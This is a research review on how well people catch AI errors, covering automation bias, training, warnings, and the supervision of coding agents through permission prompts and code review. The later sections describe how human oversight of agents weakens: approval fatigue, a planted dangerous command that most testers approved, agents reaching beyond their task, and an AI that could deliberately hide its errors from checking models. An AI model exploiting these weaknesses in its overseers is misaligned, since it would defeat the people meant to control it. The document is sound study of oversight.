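Manzey and colleagues looked more closely at the two groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses. The students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end of the session. The trust question was one of 18 in a questionnaire, so that students wouldn't guess what the researchers were interested in.

In the group that had not seen a failure, trust started fairly high and rose over the first three blocks. In the second group, the early wrong diagnosis sharply lowered trust, and the effect was still visible after five correct diagnoses. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the wrong one, and even then trust remained below the first group's level. The final failure lowered the second group's trust again, but by less than the early one had.

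Distrust that lasts this long is roughly justified by the evidence. By the rule of succession from the last section, someone who has seen 20 correct diagnoses and no wrong ones should put the chance that the next is wrong at one in 22. Seeing one wrong diagnosis as well should raise that estimate to two in 23, which is nearly twice as high.

Students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the other students. Neither group's checking changed significantly over the four blocks, even though trust was recovering in the group that had seen the failure. Someone looking only at the trust ratings would have thought that the effect of seeing the failure was wearing off.

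Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure has a more lasting effect on what people do than on how much they say they trust the system. This may be partly habit. Most diagnoses in this simulation can be verified with two to four readings, so a student used to opening them has little to gain by stopping. The extra checking doesn't seem to have added much time, since the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to confirm or reject a diagnosis.

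However, overseers also need to take in the readings they check, and four students in this experiment apparently opened every necessary reading without doing so. An early failure might also make people read more attentively, but the share of readings opened doesn't measure attention.

### Failures have to be noticed

Students in these experiments could hardly overlook the failures meant to teach them. In the missed-alarm training, they had to record every fault, and the researchers gave them feedback. In the third experiment, the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so a student who accepted the early wrong diagnosis soon discovered the mistake.

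AI systems often make errors without any signal that something has gone wrong. A lawyer who files a brief with an invented citation may hear about it weeks later or not at all. An advantage of planting faults in practice is that the trainer knows where they are and can point them out afterwards.

Manzey and colleagues don't report how many students caught the early wrong diagnosis themselves and how many accepted it and then saw the repair fail. Students who catch the error learn that checking works, while those who accept it learn that not checking has consequences. Knowing which experience does more to keep people checking would help trainers decide whether planted faults should be easy or hard to spot.

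### Could practice teach people to reject good advice?

Practice with failures could also make people too suspicious. Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Manzey and colleagues report how often students overruled a correct diagnosis (the false-alarm rate, in signal detection theory), only how often they caught a wrong one (the hit rate). Their results therefore don't show whether practice improved students' judgement or made them generally reluctant to accept advice.

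This is probably a minor problem in the simulation, because the readings clearly contradict a wrong diagnosis. When the aid is right, a suspicious student who opens the readings sees that and confirms the repair. The figures on checking also suggest that the early failure led students to gather more evidence, which is better than rejecting more diagnoses.

Many overseers can't settle their doubts so easily. Suppose a doctor gets advice from software on 100 ambiguous scans, and the software gets five of them wrong. Before training, the doctor catches two of the five errors and wrongly overrules one of the 95 correct answers, which makes four mistaken decisions. After practice with failures, the doctor catches four errors but overrules six correct answers, which makes seven. The practice might still be worthwhile if the software's errors were much more dangerous than the doctor's, but a test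 that counted only the errors caught would make it look like a clear success.

The fault rate in training may also matter. Bahner and colleagues had the aid miss two faults in ten. If the real rate is one in a thousand, trainees who expect the training rate at work will check far more than they need to, and they may stop believing the training once they find out. A trainer could tell them that faults are more frequent in training than in real use, though none of these experiments tested whether that would weaken the effect.

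### Students, and sessions of a few hours

The participants in the second and third experiments were engineering students who had spent hours learning to diagnose faults without help, and those in the third had passed a test of this skill. They could verify a diagnosis if they tried. A failure gives people like this a reason to use a skill they already have. A reviewer who can't tell a sound legal argument from a flawed one may become more anxious after seeing an AI system make a mistake, but won't necessarily get better at finding the next one.

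Error rates also varied widely between experiments that used versions of the same simulation. About 74% of Bahner and colleagues' students followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the students in the third experiment who had no earlier experience of one. The entry test and differences between the versions may explain some of this gap. Whatever the reason, the size of the benefit in one experiment is a poor guide to the benefit in a workplace.

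Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of experience with a system usually develop over months or years, while their experiments had to reproduce them within hours. Their students met the final wrong diagnosis at most about two hours after the early one. An overseer of a very reliable system might go months between noticeable errors, and the early failure would have to keep that person checking throughout to help catch the next one.

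## Do warnings, courses and clinical experience help people reject wrong AI advice?

Letting trainees experience failures takes a simulator, a trainer and several hours. It is much easier to tell people that an AI system makes mistakes, and to rely on professionals knowing their field well enough to catch them. In the Berlin experiments, a warning had less effect than experiencing a failure, but the warning was brief, and a proper course might do better.

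### Doctors with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 participating doctors had completed a 20-hour course on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

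Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wanted, a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

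For each case, the doctors proposed up to three diagnoses, listed the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and suggested next steps. Reviewers who didn't know which advice a doctor had received then scored the answers. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the top diagnosis was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

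These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three averaged about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

The trial shows that trained doctors remained vulnerable to faulty advice. If they had recognised the errors and worked out the right diagnoses themselves, the two groups would have scored about the same. But the trial can't show what effect the course had, because every doctor had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost five points to the same errors, or thirty. To measure that effect, the researchers would have needed to give the course to a random half of the doctors and then test everyone with both sound and faulty advice, since a course could also teach doctors to reject good advice.

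Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors induced automation bias, but their design can't establish that. The comparison group got correct advice on the three crucial cases, so a doctor who recognised and ignored a faulty recommendation would still have had less help than the comparison group. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial of trained doctors in Pakistan, suggests how much that help matters. Doctors scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% with conventional resources alone, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Losing that much help on half the cases would lower the average by nearly 14 points, about as much as the planted errors did. The match may be a coincidence, because the trials may have used different cases. Only a third group, working without ChatGPT, could show whether the errors misled the doctors or just left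 them without help.

In that other trial, the LLM alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. The doctors must have missed or rejected some good advice, so being more suspicious would not necessarily have improved their scores.

Medical students who had heard a lecture on AI had a similar problem. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, taught second-year students about the capabilities and limits of AI, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups gave the AI higher ratings for influence than the students whose accuracy stayed the same. The students apparently knew that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. All of them had heard the lecture, so this study can't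 show the lecture's effect either.

### Clinical experience is different from experience with the tool

A senior radiologist can have decades of clinical experience but none with a particular AI system. Years of reading scans help doctors judge a scan without the AI. After months of using the system, they may also learn where it tends to fail, or only that it rarely fails.

The best-known figures on clinical experience come from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

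| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Some of the gap between the columns may be due to right suggestions helping as well as wrong ones doing harm. The system was equally new to everyone, so the study didn't measure the effect of practice with AI. It was a simulation in which 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, and it was run when few radiologists can have had much experience with such tools.

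*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment with a better comparison, because the same nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% of the time with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. This suggests enough expertise can protect people completely against some false alarms, but there were only about three readers at each level.

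People may follow wrong AI advice even when they recognise the right answer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists categorised breast scans and decided how to manage the patients, sometimes with a wrong risk estimate from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees still put the scan in the right category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. The opposite combination, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. In the 19.4% of cases, trainees had apparently read the scan correctly but deferred to the AI anyway. This is a different failure from "looking but not seeing", and more practice at reading scans would probably not prevent it.

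There is much less evidence on clinicians' earlier use of AI. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of mammogram reading, recorded how much and how recently participants had used AI or older computer-aided detection tools. The researchers did this partly because a senior radiologist told them that many colleagues had had bad experiences with the older tools and might distrust AI as a result. If so, bad experiences could make some clinicians too suspicious of a new tool, while good ones could make others too trusting, and a single measure of "AI experience" would combine these opposite effects. None of these studies randomly assigned some clinicians to months of practice with a system and then tested whether they caught its errors better or worse than the others.

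### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested warnings in three experiments on people without medical training. Participants classified pictures of fictitious tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. The majority colour showed whether the patient had a made-up disease.

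A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was right about 50 and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same narrow 60–40 split between the colours. The researchers kept these out of the first ten samples so that people wouldn't form a bad first impression of the AI. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. They had received feedback during practice beforehand, but not on the samples themselves.

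In the first experiment, 175 students heard either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. These groups made errors on 13%, 20% and 29% of the samples where the AI was wrong. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples, because the uninformed students became more inclined to follow the AI as they went on. The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not significant, so the experiment doesn't firmly support Vicente and Matute's advice to state the error rate instead of the accuracy.

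At the end, the uninformed students estimated the AI's error rate at 22.3% on average, closer to the true 16.7% than either informed group's estimate. Yet they followed the AI more than the informed groups did.

The second experiment tested a general warning on 198 online participants. All of them read that AI recommendations can help to reduce human error, and some also read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. On the crucial samples, warned participants made errors about 17% of the time and unwarned participants about 30%. The warning didn't noticeably affect how people handled samples the AI got right, so it had not simply made them reject more advice.

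The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group who worked without the AI throughout. This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants made errors on 32% of the crucial samples, unwarned participants on 35%, and the group without AI on 4%. Unlike the trial with doctors, this comparison clearly shows that wrong advice caused mistakes.

After the AI was switched off, the error rates were 15% for people who had been warned, 24% for those who hadn't and 6% for those who had never used it. The warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment is weak evidence that the warning helped. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the lasting influence of the AI's errors, because only the unwarned group was significantly worse than the group without AI. That result doesn't show that the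 warned group did better than the unwarned group.

The second and third experiments used the same warning and almost the same procedure, but the warning's apparent benefit was about 12 points in the second and three in the third. The true effect may lie somewhere in between. A one-sentence warning could still be worth giving if it prevents a few errors, but it would not be a good reason to expect readers to catch most of them.

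### Telling people to be sceptical

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked people to doubt each piece of advice. Across four experiments, 131 participants either sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to learn or judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. They did the task alone in one session and with a simulated AI in another.

One group read that the AI was very good at the task but made some mistakes, and that they should use it. The other group got the same information in a different order, along with advice to stay cautious, treat their intuition as a useful sign of possible errors and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The AI's advice was about 90% correct at first, fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next three blocks, and then returned to 90%.

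The sceptical instruction did not help. With the AI, people's ability to tell the two kinds of picture apart (sensitivity, or d′) rose by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other. Sceptical participants accepted 44.2% of wrong advice, compared with 46.0% for the others. They also benefited slightly less from correct advice, and only this last difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. According to the paper's summary, the instruction worsened performance, which is a strong claim for such a small effect. In one of the four experiments, the instruction seemed to help.

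Scepticism wasn't much use here because participants working alone were right only about two-thirds of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, then when they disagreed with an AI that was 90% accurate, the AI would have been right about four times in five, and trusting their own judgement would have made them less accurate. Their own judgement would have been the better guide only when the advice became very poor. Over the whole session, the advice was about 80% correct and participants were about 79% correct, so they could have done as well by accepting all of it.

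Peters and Scharlau expected a period of worse advice to teach people to use the AI's advice better, but performance afterwards was the same as before. Trust fell and distrust rose, and neither recovered when the advice improved again. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, seeing a failure had a more lasting effect on checking than on trust. In Peters and Scharlau's, the bad advice affected what people said about the AI but apparently not how well they used it. One likely reason is that participants got no feedback on individual answers, so they could sense that the advice had got worse without learning which pieces were wrong.

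### Teaching people about automation errors

In the 1990s, NASA funded research on automation bias by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which 144 students monitored a simplified flight display, alone or in pairs. They had to steer, watch four gauges and respond as their aircraft passed points on a map. An automated aid told them when to act, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

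The researchers taught all the students the tasks but varied what they said about checking the aid. They told one group that it could verify the aid's instructions and a second group that it must verify all of them. A third group got the same order as the second and also learned that people tend to rely too heavily on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

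Students who were told only that they could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those who were told that they had to verify followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. Those who were taught about the two kinds of error followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member made a significant difference.

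Explaining the errors worked better than ordering people to check. But students who had the lesson still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, each of which they could have exposed by looking at a display they knew to be accurate. The lesson also didn't reduce omission errors, perhaps because nothing prompted students to check when the aid missed an event. The experiment tested people soon after the lesson, so it doesn't show how long the benefit would last in a job.

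Teaching people to get the most out of an AI system may not help them catch its errors, and may even make them worse at it. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2023) gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem on which GPT-4 tended to produce a convincing but wrong answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it. With roughly 125 people in each group, a gap as large as the one between the two GPT-4 groups would arise by chance about one time in ten. The overview may have made people more confident in the AI without helping them judge its answers.

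### Paying people and telling them the answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave people puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong and let them consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give correct answers to some puzzles and confident wrong answers to others.

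*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the first study, people without the chatbot solved about 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when it was right and about 31% when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed more than 90% of its correct answers and about 80% of its wrong ones. Access also made people more confident, even when the chatbot's advice was wrong.

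In the third study, half of the 450 participants could earn a bonus of 20 cents and found out immediately after each puzzle whether their answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20%. They don't seem to have come to distrust the chatbot in general, since Shaw and Nave found that accurate AI advice increased the gains from the incentives.

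This is one of the larger improvements in the research on wrong advice, though people still accepted 58% of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave combined money and feedback, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Money could have made people think harder from the first puzzle. Feedback could help only after the first answer, but it would have shown people when trusting the chatbot had just led them to a wrong answer. The session was very short, so the study doesn't show whether people would stay alert after the bonuses and feedback stopped.

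### Why the results differ

The table lists the measures. Each study used a different task and counted errors in its own way, so the sizes of the improvements aren't directly comparable across rows.

| Measure | Wrong advice followed without it | Wrong advice followed with it | Accuracy of people working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told that 20% of advice is wrong (Vicente and Matute) | 29% | 13% | Not measured |
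| General warning, second experiment (Vicente and Matute) | about 30% | about 17% | Not measured |
| General warning, third experiment (Vicente and Matute) | 35% | 32% | 96% |
| Instruction to be sceptical (Peters and Scharlau) | 46% | 44% | about 67% |
| Order to verify (Skitka) | 64% | 55% | 97%, on missed events in a related study |
| Lesson about automation errors (Skitka) | 64% | 43% | 97%, on missed events in a related study |
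| Bonus and immediate feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 80% | 58% | about 46%, in their first study |

Some of the difference depends on whether people could have found the error. Anyone who looked carefully at the tissue samples or the flight gauges could see that the advice was wrong, so a measure that made people look had a good chance of working. Participants who judged real and fake images often couldn't tell them apart, however carefully they looked. Some of the answers counted as following wrong advice will also have been mistakes they would have made alone. Shaw and Nave's puzzles fall in between, because many people could solve them with effort but more than half of the unaided attempts failed. This may be why people accepted so many wrong answers even when they had money at stake.

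The effect of a warning also depends on what people already knew. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, the unwarned group had read only that AI reduces human error, so the warning gave the other group new information. Peters and Scharlau told both of their groups that the AI made mistakes, and Skitka told all the students that the aid was imperfect. Repeating or stressing this then did little. Most people who use chatbots at work have presumably seen a disclaimer already, so another one will probably add little. Peters and Scharlau mention a study in which a disclaimer reduced over-reliance, possibly because it stayed visible throughout. But Skitka's "Verify" prompt appeared with every instruction and had no detectable effect, so visibility is unlikely to be the full explanation.

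A general warning has a more basic weakness: it applies equally to right and wrong advice. In signal detection theory, it can shift the criterion by making people more willing to object. It can improve sensitivity only if it leads them to gather more evidence and that evidence separates good advice from bad. Skitka's lesson was more specific, because it described the mistake people make and how to avoid it.

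A warning can also point to particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors who had taken AI training judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour, derived from three LLMs of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the extra information helped doctors whom training had not fully protected.

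However, the traffic light did part of the overseer's job by showing doctors where to look, which doesn't necessarily make them better at noticing errors without it. It also depends on the other models detecting the error. They may do this well when a researcher has planted the error in one model's answer, but less well when all the models are wrong in the same way. A system that deliberately hid its errors might fool the other models as well as the doctor.

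Unlike an advance warning, feedback identifies which advice was wrong, after people have decided whether to follow it. The uninformed students in Vicente and Matute's first experiment estimated the AI's error rate well without feedback, but still followed 29% of the wrong advice. Peters and Scharlau's participants noticed when the advice got worse, but still accepted about 45% of the wrong advice. Shaw and Nave's participants who got feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers as those who didn't, although the bonus may account for some of the difference. An experiment that tested a warning, a bonus and feedback separately on the same people would settle how much feedback contributes. Feedback would be harder to provide in a clinic than in a puzzle experiment, because a doctor who follows wrong advice may not find out until the patient comes back months later.

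## What happens when people supervise AI agents and review AI-written code?

A programmer who supervises a coding agent may have to make dozens of small decisions in an hour, whereas a doctor who consults a chatbot gets one answer per case and has some time to weigh it. Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, it can show a permission prompt, which the programmer approves or refuses. When the agent finishes, the programmer also has to judge the code. Both checks are needed because a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the finished code, and harmless commands can produce wrong code.

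### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic ran the largest experiment on permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

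Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Given the sample size, the true rate for testers like these is probably between about 11.5% and 16%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline matters more than the average here, because 50 harmless prompts are a short stretch of fault-free use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving prompts stop paying close attention to them. It also argues more broadly that long use of AI systems weakens the abilities that oversight requires. It is a position paper based on earlier research. The decline within a session supports only the claim about approval fatigue. Testers probably stopped reading the prompts, since nobody forgets what a dangerous command looks like in the course of 50 prompts.

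Even that is uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't report randomizing whether each tester got the command early or late. If it appeared after a set time, for example, the testers who had answered the most prompts by then would be those who clicked fastest, and they might have missed it whenever it appeared.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell whether they became less able to spot danger or more reluctant to object. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of prompts. If testers refused harmless commands at that rate throughout, a fall in the hit rate from 17% to 5% would mean that their sensitivity (d′) dropped from about 0.93 to 0.24, not much better than guessing. But if their refusals of harmless commands also fell, from 3% to about 0.5%, d′ would not have changed. One tester would refuse too few harmless commands to measure such a small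 change, but a thousand testers would probably refuse enough.

The low average also has limits as evidence. The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Nobody showed the same commands to similar testers one at a time and told them to look for danger, so we don't know how many would have recognised the threat if they had read it. Anthropic published the result in an article announcing that automated review would replace most of these prompts by default, which gave it a reason to make human review look bad. That doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but an independent replication would be valuable.

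In Anthropic's figures from real use, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. This makes it unlikely that they approve whatever an agent puts in front of them. However, a plan appears once and concerns the user's own goals, and the user can reject it simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that people are good at finding errors in plans.

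The 97% also leaves out people who have stopped seeing some of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Careful reviewers who don't read the prompts

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about both habits. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not significant, which suggests that inattention to approval prompts is not just a matter of character.

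About 21% of the developers often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without looking closely, while 36% did so for requests to use the internet or outside tools. Those who gave agents more independence tended to approve more requests without close review, and they did not compensate by setting up more safeguards.

Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. The survey took place at a single time, so it can't show whether hearing about incidents makes people less careful. Developers who approve a lot may instead be more likely to run into trouble.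 Still, the survey provides no evidence that awareness alone makes people check, which is consistent with the weak effects of repeated warnings in the last section.

These are people's accounts of their own habits, and a developer can approve a request quickly because it is obviously safe. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people checked the agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Some of this is a sensible way to save effort, but time pressure doesn't make a command safer. The researchers also warn designers not to treat a run of approvals as a settled preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

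Rarity can't be the only reason people approve things they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Participants either approved actions one at a time, had a model review them, or wrote their own rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues report that the rules blocked less overreach than either of the other methods, and that a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked.

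People let through unwanted actions even when these made up more than a third of the total. They may not have recognised them as unwanted. Looking at a user's bank account can seem helpful when the user is planning a trip, whereas the command the testers planted was clearly dangerous. To catch overreach, an overseer has to read the prompt, remember what they asked for, and compare it with what the agent proposes.

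### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

The first section's figures on experienced users come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users used full automatic approval in more sessions (over 40% after 750 sessions, up from about 20%), but they also interrupted the agent more often (in 9% of turns, up from 5%). A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong, rather than a loss of attention.

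Greater use of automatic approval could by itself increase interruptions, even if users had not become better at spotting trouble. Users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, while those on automatic approval have to interrupt it. If experience changed only how often people used automatic approval, and both kinds of session had the same number of turns, the interruption rate would rise from 5% to 9% only if users interrupted about 21% of turns under automatic approval and 1% otherwise. That gap seems too large for automatic approval to explain the whole rise, but a smaller gap could explain part of it. A fairer comparison would count refused prompts as well as interruptions.

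Anthropic suggests two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people learning to change the product's default setting, which is to ask for approval. The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users, who may have supervised agents differently from the start. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions averaged about five or more a day.

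The reasons users interrupt agents don't settle whether practice makes them better at catching misbehaviour. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, sort 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. Only some of these interruptions caught an error, and the categories don't separate a programmer who noticed a subtle mistake from one who forgot to mention something at the start.

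How good an interruption rate is depends on how many errors there were to catch. An agent might go wrong in 10% of a beginner's turns but 30% of an expert's, because the expert's projects are harder. If every interruption stopped a different error, a beginner who interrupted 5% of turns would catch half of the errors, while an expert who interrupted 9% would catch 30% of them. If the projects were equally difficult, the expert would catch the larger share. The Decoder points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening, but without an error count, we can't tell whether that is negligence or good judgement.

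People may also intervene less because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Defects in code that passes its tests

An experiment with planted faults can supply the missing count. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers, mostly of intermediate skill, built six small features in Python with a coding agent that edited the file directly. Participants could read and change the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing in a feature, they had to get it through automatic checks, which the researchers had warned them covered only basic functions.

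The six tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task. For another, it had a silent defect, which the automatic checks missed. For the third, it had an error that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. Each participant saw the three kinds of code in the same order in both rounds, but the order varied between participants. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done.

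One task was to add up customers' charges, refunds and cancellations. The planted fault made the code ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose it.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

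| | First round, of 36 | Second round, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that showed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Almost everyone did some extra checking in both rounds, so counting checks would have shown no improvement. In the second round, more of the checks were relevant, and participants were better at interpreting the results. When they had evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. After allowing for differences between tasks, only the gains in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant.

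The five cases in which people had the evidence on screen and didn't see what it meant resemble the "looking but not seeing" of the life-support experiments, but they were a small part of the problem. In 23 of the 71 cases, participants did only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. These programmers had to work out what could be wrong before they could test for it, whereas most of the students in the life-support simulation knew which readings to open.

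Everybody got feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect on the improvement from that of an hour's practice with the tools. Some participants credited the feedback. One said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Some participants might also have noticed that the order of conditions repeated. Learning that an experiment contains traps is not quite the same as learning to supervise an agent, since real work seldom has a silent defect in every third task.

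Participants succeeded only if they repaired the defect, so distrusting the agent more would not by itself have raised the score. The paper doesn't report how often people damaged code that was already correct, which would show how much harm any extra suspicion did.

### Skill and confidence

Python beginners fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relation to success, and people who often delegated work to agents were no more thorough than those who seldom did.

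This small study directly tested whether practice with AI agents makes people better overseers, and it found no effect in either direction. It had only 36 participants, who rated their own experience, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The agent was also a research version with planted faults, so anything participants had learned about the habits of their usual agent might not have applied. The skill figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

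When participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five in 34 of 43 cases (79%). In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when they had missed the defect and 4.30 when they had fixed it. Learning their results didn't make the ratings much more informative, as the second-round averages were 3.94 and 4.22. An organisation could therefore have learned very little from these ratings about which code to review again.

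Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The rating was useful mainly for comparing each person's work across tasks, because people used the scale differently. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they recognised the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing it.

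### Does a visible failure put people on guard?

In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants overall didn't look harder at the agent's work after code had visibly failed its checks. They fixed 38.9% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. The researchers had expected closer scrutiny after a failure because, in interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user recalled that finding an invented article among an AI's citations "snapped me out of it".

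This comparison is less clean than it looks. By the second round, everyone had already met a visible failure in the first, so many of the "before" cases weren't really before. It also hides a large difference in timing. When the silent defect came straight after the visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11 (9.1%). (The two groups add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, so one of the paper's counts seems to be out by one.)

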